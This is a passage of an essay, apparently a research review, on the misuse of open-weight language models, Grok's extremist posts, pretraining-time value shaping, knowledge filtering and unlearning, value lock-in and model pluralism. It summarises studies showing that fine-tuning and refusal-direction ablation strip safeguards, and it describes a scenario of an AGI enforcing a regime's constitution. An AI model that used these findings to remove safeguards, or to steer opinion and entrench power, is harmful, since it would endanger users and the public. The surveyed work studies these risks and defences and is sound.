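**A group with open weights** faces no inspection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards, and that nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights. It puts open models only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Many businesses now build products on open-weight models, so the skills and tools for adapting them are common, and more than a handful of experts could misuse them. Linked values also cause such a group little trouble. If it wants a malicious model, broad malice is no drawback, and if it runs the model privately and publishes only selected text, outsiders cannot test the model.

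The model's owner can change the pretraining data, the post-training, the system prompt and the monitoring, and no provider can stop them. The only protection left is that someone might notice, and the main evidence on that premise comes from Grok.

### Could Grok have been moderately right-wing?

In *The Road to MechaHitler*, Krugman argues that something like Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 was bound to happen once xAI tried to make Grok less "politically correct". He writes that language models usually summarize informed opinion well, and that the American right has committed itself to positions that informed opinion rejects. His examples are AI summaries he got from Google, which stated that climate change is real and that tax cuts rarely pay for themselves. He thinks xAI could move Grok to the right only by getting it to endorse conspiracy theories, many of them antisemitic.

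Ryan Cooper's different explanation, in The American Prospect, is that developers train models to be kind, helpful and truthful, so training one to be "anti-woke" activates every antisocial association in the language, much as training on insecure code does in emergent misalignment. An owner could train a new model on "conservatism minus the Nazis", he writes, but this would be extremely expensive, and the model would be weaker than its rivals because it would have so much less text to learn from. The researcher Andreas Schou told Cooper that there is really only one language model, the distribution of natural language.

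In *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*, Goedecke argues that shaping a model's personality is difficult because a developer discovers it among the many in the training text and can't choose which traits lie close together. Pushing a model toward the political right also pushes it toward neighbouring traits. He thinks the same thing happens in the other direction, as when Google's image generator, pushed toward diversity, drew black Nazis. He also doubts that such closeness means much morally, since Dungeons & Dragons would have been close to satanic sacrifice in text from the 1980s.

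Krugman's explanation works best for questions that evidence can settle. But much of conservatism doesn't contradict any expert finding. A person or a model could oppose abortion, or want tax cuts while accepting that they will reduce revenue. Cooper's comparison with training on insecure code is weaker than it looks, because those examples showed an assistant deceiving the user. Whether right-leaning examples suggest a similarly malicious character presumably depends on how they're written.

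The best reply, *Alignment fine tuning is character writing*, starts from this point. It describes a model that was given a 300-word description of a half-French character, who started talking about wine and cheese without being asked. When the prompt included the full text of the story, the portrayal became convincing. In another test, a Llama base model received the instructions that xAI had published, including the line that called Grok "maximally based" (a term of praise in right-wing internet culture), along with sample dialogues based on replies to one of Musk's posts. Under the invented name "Grak", the model reproduced Grok's answers about Hitler. When a model has little material about a character, it therefore seems to produce the crudest stereotype that fits.

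One proposed remedy is a large body of training examples written by people who know the relevant culture well, which might take as much work as writing a season of prestige television. Claude, by comparison, comes across as a liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley, but as a detailed character rather than a caricature. Four days after the episode, Musk complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both extremes.

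The essay's experiments support only the diagnosis, because its author didn't build the conservative model. Other evidence suggests that an owner could build one. Paschalides and colleagues' small models learned positions between the extremes, and later versions of Grok gave partisan answers in tests but nothing like "MechaHitler".

The strongest evidence for Krugman's side comes from Graham and colleagues. Their economics examples were written in dry academic prose, but models trained on them still expressed extreme views on other subjects. However, 200 examples on one subject is the kind of thin training data that the character-writing essay warns about. Crude fine-tuning may also make models somewhat extreme whatever its content, as it seems to have done with Terry's models, which were trained on sports preferences.

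Linked values therefore seem to protect the public mainly from owners who rush. A patient owner could test the model privately, add training examples wherever it went further than intended, and release it once the slant was mild. That owner would be more worrying, because users are less likely to notice a mild slant than a chatbot that praises Hitler.

### Writing values into pretraining

If post-training is easy to strip away, a developer could try to instill the desired values earlier, during pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) do this from the first token in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution and had a language model apply it to the training documents in first-person comments averaging 53 tokens. A marker precedes each comment, and the same marker introduces the assistant's replies in post-training. They want the model to learn one well-defined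 character throughout pretraining, so that post-training only has to connect that character to the Assistant.

The corpus had about 500 million documents. The researchers added comments to every document that a classifier rated as harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text. Together, these made up about 10 percent of the documents. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The training data included the comments throughout pretraining for some models, only in the final stage for others, and never for the rest. All the models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, whose answers expressed the same character.

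One test used moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. At the larger scale, the model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, but at the smaller scale the difference was only about 2 points. Adding comments only in the final stage didn't help with the dilemmas, but it did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals.

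Two further experiments bear on misuse. In the first, the researchers removed the direction in the models' activations that produces refusals. All the models became vulnerable to harmful requests, and those trained with comments lost the most resistance. But the models that had seen comments from the start still did best on the dilemmas and on following the constitution. In the second, the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. Every model's scores on values fell, though the same models kept their lead. Direct harmful requests succeeded between 20 and 60 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent, but mixing in 3,000 safety examples kept the rate near 2 percent.

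The method protects values better than it protects refusals, and someone who wants help with a crime mostly needs to get past the refusals. It is unclear how well the values would survive a deliberate attack, because neither experiment tried to teach the model opposing values. The researchers measured values by the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options, not by the models' free-form answers. The improvement on the dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training answers matched the character from pretraining, so a group that downloaded the base model and post-trained it differently might lose that improvement without trying to.

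The method does not protect against misuse by the model's owner. Whoever writes the constitution decides which character the model learns, so an owner with a political programme could write a constitution that teaches a different character.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The other approach is to keep a model from learning something. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents with two or more terms from a list, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. The stricter version, without the classifier, removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text and found that filtering caused no loss of unrelated abilities.

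O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been filtered out, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but didn't affect the filtered models. They admit that 10,000 steps isn't very many for a determined attacker. They think good training material may be the bigger obstacle, since the harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

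Later work compares filtering with unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual dangerous tokens instead of whole documents. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the missing knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after this filtering as after unlearning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers the unwanted knowledge into parameters that the developer can then delete. The resulting model resists fine-tuning about as well as one trained on strictly filtered data.

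Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the removed text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made that text less predictable to the model. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
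|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The advantage grows with model size, reaching about twenty times for the largest model. But two million tokens is only around fifteen novels' worth of text, and medical writing is easy to find. This kind of resistance helps most when the missing text is hard to find.

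A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding a post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of such topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for released weights but, for this reason, advises against relying on it alone. Developers of biological models already use filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes, but other researchers improved some of the model's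 dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes.

None of this protects a model's values. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They cite work by other teams in which models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. One proposed explanation is that a model must be able to recognise bad behaviour in order to avoid it. Political views are presumably propensities too, since arguing for a cause takes no rare facts and the material for doing so is spread across the whole corpus. Filtering can therefore hinder a group that downloads a model for help with a pathogen, but it does very little to hinder one that wants propaganda.

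## The argument that the default entrenches values

Claim 6 was that the default entrenches the values of the present, which can do harm even if nobody misuses the default. Millions of people ask models ordinary questions, and if the answers reflect what people believed when they wrote the training text, those beliefs may last longer than they otherwise would.

### What lock-in means

Value lock-in occurs when the values of one time or group become very hard to change. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it more strictly as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth, which no chatbot has come close to causing.

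Under lock-in, new experience and better arguments largely stop changing people's opinions. Lock-in is different from bias, which is a lean at one moment that a developer can remove in a model's next version. A model with no bias, whose answers matched today's public exactly, could still lock in today's opinions if everybody relied on it for a century and nobody updated it. Slow change isn't lock-in either, because a reform that gains one point of support a year instead of two still succeeds eventually. Stable agreement isn't lock-in if people still agree for good reasons. Nearly everyone thinks that parents shouldn't sell their children, and their great-grandchildren will probably agree, presumably because the reasons will still be good.

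Lock-in is hard to define precisely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that defining it as a state nobody can leave omits an important case, in which the people in power could change course but never choose to. Under the definition the essay prefers, from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, powerful actors might end up with many different values before a global lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

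### Where the idea comes from

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned of "value-lock", in which technology built on language models perpetuates older, less inclusive ways of thinking. Social movements work partly by changing language. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write about earlier ones. Training data collected before the movement would contain none of these changes, and even later data could leave out movements that journalists ignored, or covered only when a protest turned violent.

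Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with social change. That now seems mistaken, since the leading developers release new models several times a year. Their concern that training data would miss movements that leave little written record has held up better.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a different danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In passages quoted in Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may set. His example is China, where many philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought but the culture had become much more rigid by the Song dynasty. He thinks the world is now in a similarly open period and that AI could end it. Writing allowed ideas to influence society for thousands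 of years, and AI might extend that to millions.

The mechanism is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can. In the extracts in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill worries that such software doesn't age and that anyone who has it can copy it exactly. Rulers could therefore give it their own goals, and it could go on enforcing them long after the rulers died.

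Lock-in by the corpus happens when models spread the values of old text, although nobody set out to preserve those values. It differs from lock-in by an owner, in which whoever controls the models chooses the values and stops other people from changing them.

### The argument from the corpus

The argument that broad pretraining entrenches mainstream values has five steps:

1. Models state the values of past text.
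2. They hold to those values as the world changes.
3. Their users move toward the same values.
4. The models' output returns to the corpus, where later models learn from it.
5. Nothing outside this loop corrects it.

Models trained on historical text provide some support for the first step. The second step doesn't depend on elasticity, because a model keeps its default unless someone retrains it or instructs it differently. The later steps are more doubtful.

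### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study the loop as a whole, starting with a mathematical model in which one language model and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person measures it repeatedly, with random error, and the people never talk to one another. They report their estimates and confidence to the language model, which combines the reports and sends back the result. Each person then combines that result with their own measurements.

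Let λ₁ be the weight the language model gives to a person's report, and λ₂ the weight a person gives to the language model's report. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value.

The trouble comes from double counting. People treat the language model's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports. Each round trip multiplies the weight of the old evidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 0.9, the old evidence has about half a percent of its original weight after 50 round trips, and newer measurements outweigh it. If the product is 1.1, the old evidence has 117 times its original weight, and new measurements can't outweigh it.

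Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to reach the true number if the product is 1 or less, and certain not to if it is greater. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions bring the product above 1. They add that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a huge number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it treats any estimate that isn't exactly right as false. The loop preserves an average of many people's early measurements, which could be very close to the truth if their errors are independent, as the model assumes. But people often share moral errors, and averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most of a society holds, so a loop that amplified early opinion could do much more damage than the model implies. It is also unclear what would count as measuring a value.

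The next simulations used opinions instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions based on posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that read everyone's opinion and sent back a summary. The simulated people then revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority.

One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court. Opinions began in two camps, averaging about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds had gathered around 0.9. On all four topics, the group ended up near one end of the scale or the other.

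Simple averaging would have left the Ginsburg group near the middle, so something else must have pushed it to one side. GPT-4.1 Nano may write summaries that are more firmly worded than their sources, or it may have its own bias on the topic. Because the same model simulated every member, the group also lacked the differences in temperament and experience that keep real people's views apart. Qiu and colleagues accept that the simulations are simplified, and want later ones to include new evidence from outside the group.

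They took evidence of real use from WildChat, a dataset of roughly 838,000 conversations spanning a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, from general at the top to specific at the bottom. Diversity is high if the branches of two randomly chosen concepts meet only near the top. The main analysis used the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

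If talking to models narrows people's ideas, diversity in users' messages should fall over time. It fell for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. If new versions also feed users' own ideas back to them, the trend should turn downward whenever a new version arrives. On the main measure, it did so at all three updates with enough data. But at one of these updates, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant downturn. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures showed a downturn after updates, but only two of the downturns were significant.

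Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Their method assumes that everything else that affects users' messages changes smoothly, which may be false. They also measured the range of concepts in those messages, while the hypothesis is about users' opinions. A thousand people arguing about abortion use a narrower range of concepts than a thousand asking about different religious festivals, but their opinions may be much further apart. A single year of data also can't show that a change is irreversible.

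### Do unsteered models move anyone?

The third step, that users move toward a model's default, is the easiest to test on people. Aldahoul and colleagues tested it in a randomized experiment with 1,523 Americans. Each participant said whether they supported four policy proposals, on guns, immigration, policing and taxes, usually after a three-minute conversation with a model about the proposal.

For each topic, the researchers chose models that leaned especially far left or right. In the steered conversations, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to argue for its side. In the unsteered ones, they instructed the same models only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants couldn't see which kind of conversation they were having.

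Steered models moved opinion toward their side by 10.6 percentage points more than unsteered ones. Unsteered models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Models told to present both sides didn't move opinion either.

This result is a serious problem for the argument from the corpus, which works only if ordinary answers change people's minds. One reason for it may be that the models hardly expressed their lean in free conversation. Unsteered conversations ended on the side of the model's measured position only 50 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for steered ones.

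The experiment doesn't rule out a slow pull, though. The top of the confidence interval corresponds very roughly to 1.4 points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of a single conversation to fade within days or weeks, but note that people return to the same assistants repeatedly, which could renew a small shift or add to it. Settling this would take a study lasting months.

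Other research also suggests that deliberate persuasion has much more effect than a default. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues. GPT-4's texts, though tailored to each reader, changed attitudes no more than neutral text did. Texts from a small Llama model trained on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations more than texts from a version trained only on the conspiracy material.

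The effects of AI persuasion can also last. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the AI in that study was trying to change people's minds.

Models can also affect opinion without persuading the people who use them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the original author's meaning. Gemma 3 12B made the posts it improved more favourable to every topic except atheism. Models from other developers had broadly similar effects. Clearer writing doesn't explain this, because it should have made supporters' posts more favourable and opponents'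 posts more hostile.

Small edits could add up as people read and respond to one another's posts. In a simple case of Tsirtsis and colleagues' network model, with invented numbers, suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person gives that opinion a weight of 0.2 and what they read a weight of 0.8, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.8. A single edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53, but average opinion eventually settles at about 0.59.

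This is amplification rather than lock-in, because people in the network never entirely lose their original opinions. If the platform removed the editing tool, the average would drift back to 0.5. The more lasting risk is that the edited posts become training text. A later model would learn them as the posters' own opinions, and nobody could easily filter them out as AI-written.

### How much a lagging model slows change

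As an invented example of a small, steady pull, suppose that support for a reform would rise by 2 percentage points a year if nobody used language models. Suppose also that models pull opinion back each year by a tenth of the gap between the public's view and the view reflected in the models' answers.

If the models always trail the public by three years, the gap is three years' worth of change. Writing *v* for the change per year:

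*v* = 2 − 0.1 × 3*v*, so *v* = 2/1.3 ≈ 1.5

Support still rises, by about 1.5 points a year. A reform that would have taken 20 years to gain 40 points now takes 26.

If developers never update the models, the gap between public opinion and the models' view widens until the pull is as strong as the push. The pull is a tenth of the gap and the push is 2 points, so opinion stops moving when the gap reaches 20 points. The table shows how many points of support the reform has gained, assuming that the frozen models start out in agreement with the public and that the effect of the lagging models has already settled.

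| Years | No models | Models three years behind | Models never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| 20 | 40 | 31 | 18 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 19 |

Opinion therefore locks in when the model is frozen, whereas even models that stayed ten years out of date would only halve the speed of change. But the two cases look much alike for the first decade, so opinion could be well on its way to a standstill before people noticed anything worse than a delay.

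This also shows why it matters whether models' output ends up in later training data. If each model learns its opinions mostly from the answers of earlier ones, the default can stay nearly the same even when a developer releases a new model every few months.

The assumption that the pull grows in proportion to the gap is questionable. People might well stop listening to an assistant, or switch to another one, if it condemned things most of them had come to accept. In that case, even a frozen model would only delay the reform.

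Tomašev and colleagues analyse a similar process in more detail. In their model, everyone has a personal assistant that gradually learns its user's values. The assistant pulls the user toward its slightly outdated picture of those values with strength α, and updates the picture at rate λ. Meanwhile, social and economic conditions pull the user toward whatever values suit them best, with strength *w*. If the best-suited values move at a constant speed *s*, users eventually trail them by:

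(*s*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

The researchers' standard settings make α and λ equal, so the assistant doubles the distance. Users still end up changing at full speed, but further behind, because the pressure to adapt grows with the distance. In the invented example, the push is always 2 points a year, so the lag slows their change. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on why values change. A campaign may push at a fairly steady rate, whereas a norm against married women working comes under increasing strain as families need two incomes.

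Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, very large change in conditions. Users with a weak assistant (α = 0.1) adapted quickly. Users with a strong assistant (α = 0.5) were still poorly adapted to the new conditions when the simulation ended, and they kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them.

In these equations, the best-suited values always serve people better, so any delay in adopting them counts as a loss. The researchers acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary. If a society were becoming crueller, the same lag would slow that change, and people would welcome the delay.

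### Who does the revising

Because fine-tuning is cheap, the pretraining corpus is much less likely to lock in a model's values. A developer who thought the default was out of date could change it without waiting for the text on the web to change. An old value then survives mainly because the people who run the model approve of that value or haven't noticed it.

But the ability to revise a default isn't equally useful to everyone. In the example of a language model from 1950, a group campaigning to repeal laws against homosexuality could have fine-tuned a copy to argue its case, but most people would have kept using the original. Only the company behind the original could have changed the answers they got, and it might have had commercial or political reasons not to.

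The same company could also revise the default in a direction hardly anyone wanted. Aldahoul and colleagues warn that whoever offers the cheapest or most widely used model could influence opinion without users noticing, and that wealthy people may fund models as political investments, as they already do with newspapers. Their results make deliberate steering a more plausible threat than a slow drift toward the corpus, since only the steered models changed anyone's mind.

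It may take very little to steer a model toward one side of an issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on X that has Grok explain posts to readers. Grok supplied supporting context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions.

Steering opinion doesn't by itself lock in values, because a later owner could write different instructions. Forethought describes how a dominant government might prevent that. The government would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of its weights in several places. Later systems would keep learning and might drift, so the government would periodically reload the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could secure permanent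 loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

Today's models would be unreliable for preserving a constitution because a little training easily changes them. Storing a copy of the original model avoids this problem, since the copy doesn't change unless someone trains it. In both kinds of lock-in, the danger comes from people deferring to a model that stays the same.

Hanson is sceptical of the scenario. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, but their values change all the time, so immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. Stability would require some power to take over the world without its own values changing, which he thinks unlikely. Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause and neglects institutions. Writing didn't reduce the number of ideas in circulation, and most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values resulted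 from conquest.

Both objections seem largely right, so entrenchment seems to depend less on the models themselves than on who controls them and whether users can switch. A single company or government that controlled the assistant everyone uses could entrench its values even if the technology were easy to modify. Entrenchment is much harder if users can leave for a rival whose owner holds different values, even if the models are rarely updated.

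### Can the mainstream revise itself?

A default could also preserve a way of revising values. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill contrasts values that are "narrow-minded, parochial, and unreflective" with values that are open-minded and morally exploratory. He thinks it would be best to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but if some lock-in is unavoidable, he would prefer the exploratory kind. Forethought likewise counts a procedure for how values should change as part of the values themselves.

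Mainstream opinion in many countries includes ideas that help people revise it. Most people there accept that earlier generations made terrible moral mistakes, that minorities should be free to argue, and that evidence matters. The training text also records how past reforms happened and includes the reformers' own arguments. A model that learned all this could help people revise the views it states by default.

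However, people and models can hold a principle without applying it consistently. Talkie, for example, endorsed equality but didn't apply it to everyone. Reformers got people to apply their principles by pointing out the contradiction, often for decades, when most didn't want to hear it.

Presenting several sides helps because it keeps minority arguments in view, but models do this only for questions people already recognize as disputed. If later generations decide that eating meat was a grave wrong, they may notice that today's models suggested meat recipes when asked for dinner plans and mentioned the moral objection only when someone asked about it.

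Some researchers want developers to design AI systems whose values can be revised. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that current alignment methods ignore how values change over time. It offers tests of whether a method can follow changing values, anticipate moral progress and manage the feedback between people and models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also recommends systems that respond to evolving moral views, but warns that letting their goals drift unintentionally would be a serious mistake.

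Progress is hard to tell from mere change. A model that extrapolated the trends of 1930s Europe would have predicted dreadful values. Somebody has to decide which changes a model should follow, which again raises the question of who revises its values. MacAskill describes a related difficulty, the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent the lock-in of particular values. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to protect open debate in this way could itself freeze values.

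A more modest standard would be that a model should help people argue against its default as well as it helps them argue for it. Researchers could test this with the historical models, because we now know which unpopular causes of their period later won. They could ask the 1930 model for the best case for interracial marriage, then compare its answer with what campaigners wrote. If the model's arguments were good, the prejudice in its default would have been much less of an obstacle to people trying to change it.

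## What a shared default does to pluralism

A model's pluralism is its ability to represent and serve people whose reasonable views differ. A shared default could damage pluralism without locking in anyone's values, because people who disagree with the default may get worse help. Researchers and commentators mean at least four different things when they say a model should respect disagreement, and a model can do well on one and badly on the others.

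### Four kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.
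- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a chosen outlook on request, such as a religion, a culture or a school of philosophy.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as a chosen population does. If 30 percent of Brazilians would answer "no", the model answers "no" in about 30 percent of attempts.

Diversity between models is a fourth kind, and it is a property of the market as a whole. It exists if the available models give different answers from one another, even if each model never varies its own answer.

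Suppose that 60 percent of a country thinks doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill adults die, 30 percent thinks they never should, and 10 percent would leave each case to a court. A model that set out all three positions in every reply would be pluralist in the Overton sense. Its replies wouldn't reflect how opinion is divided in the population, since they would all be alike. It wouldn't be steerable either, if it still gave all three positions when a Catholic hospice asked for the Church's.

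A model could instead pick one position per conversation, choosing the three positions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. It would match the population exactly, but each person would hear only one view. Another model might answer yes by default and write an excellent Catholic argument on request, which helps only people who know to ask for it. Or four companies might each sell a dogmatic model, with two in favour, one against and one for leaving the question to the courts. That market would be diverse, but none of its models would be pluralist in any other sense.

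Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition of pluralism at once. Someone also has to decide how to apply each definition. If a model treats too wide a range of answers as reasonable, it creates a false balance between good and bad evidence. A model that matches a population's opinions repeats the harmful ones in proportion, and it is unclear which population a chatbot with users everywhere should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that steering a model to a different answer isn't enough, because the model may misrepresent the outlook it has adopted.

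Varied answers alone don't make a model pluralist. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that post-trained models answered related questions about women's rights consistently but were less consistent about euthanasia. People in the study showed a similar pattern. If a model supports euthanasia in one answer and opposes it in the next, its answers vary with the question, and that variation may not resemble the disagreement among people.

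### How similar the answers are

The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations with chatbots, 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety. They converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors. A similarity near 0 means that two answers have little in common, and 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction.

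In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a line of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

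Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a proper comparison. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent were above 0.8.

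Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also reread the metaphors and found that 90 percent of the original answers used a river, while only 3 percent used a weaver, which Jiang and colleagues had named as the second main idea. This corrects the description of the results but hardly makes the models look more varied.

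Comparing time to a river might not be a flaw in the models, since people have made the same comparison since antiquity. Neither study had a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) does compare models with people, though on different tasks. People and five open models listed uses for everyday objects, listed unrelated words and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. The researchers counted a human response as "covered" if at least one model response was close to it in meaning. They then compared the models with a second group of human responses of the same size.

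| Task | Covered by a model | Covered by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 35% | 89% |
| Unrelated words | 39% | 89% |
| Fan fiction | 47% | 89% |

More random settings raised the models' coverage to between 50 and 55 percent. The models did worst on unusual responses, such as fan fiction with characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Each model added to a combined pool helped less than the last, and the pool still covered less than the human sample. So, at least for these models (7 to 32 billion parameters), choosing between developers gives users much less variety than choosing between people would.

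Prompting can make individual ideas more novel, but it may not widen the range of ideas that models produce. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompting made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still converged, mostly on digital technology.

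### From metaphors to values

It matters more if chatbots give everyone answers that express the same values than if they give everyone the same river metaphor. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among several prepared answers that expressed different values.

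The researchers scored these choices on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. For example, a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a reply that draws on their faith or one that says healing takes time. The second runs from economic and physical security to individual autonomy and self-expression. In every country, people's scores varied widely around a balanced middle.

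Twenty-one models then answered the same requests in their own words. In English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which held only 41 percent of people's scores. The shared default on these dimensions is therefore farther from the middle than the public median is. The comparison is imperfect because people chose from prepared answers, while the models wrote their own and GPT-4o judged them. The models leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and security values.

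*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five GPT models with national surveys and finds that all five resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For the later models, naming a country in the prompt improved the match with that country's survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries. *Are you there Grok?*, published in The Argument, describes a small test in which the journalist Kelsey Piper asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek 15 questions. The models expressed liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them.

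*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several possible causes, including overlapping web data, similar architectures and overlapping post-training methods. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but another of their experiments suggests how post-training could contribute. They had 25 people rate each answer and compared these ratings with reward models' scores. The ratings and scores agreed less when several answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. A developer who trains an assistant on such scores could therefore teach it to favour one answer where people would have accepted several.

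### Training that widens the range

Post-training seems to narrow the spread of answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared several base models with their post-trained versions, using questions from international opinion surveys. After post-training, the distance between Llama 2 13B's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means the distributions are identical.

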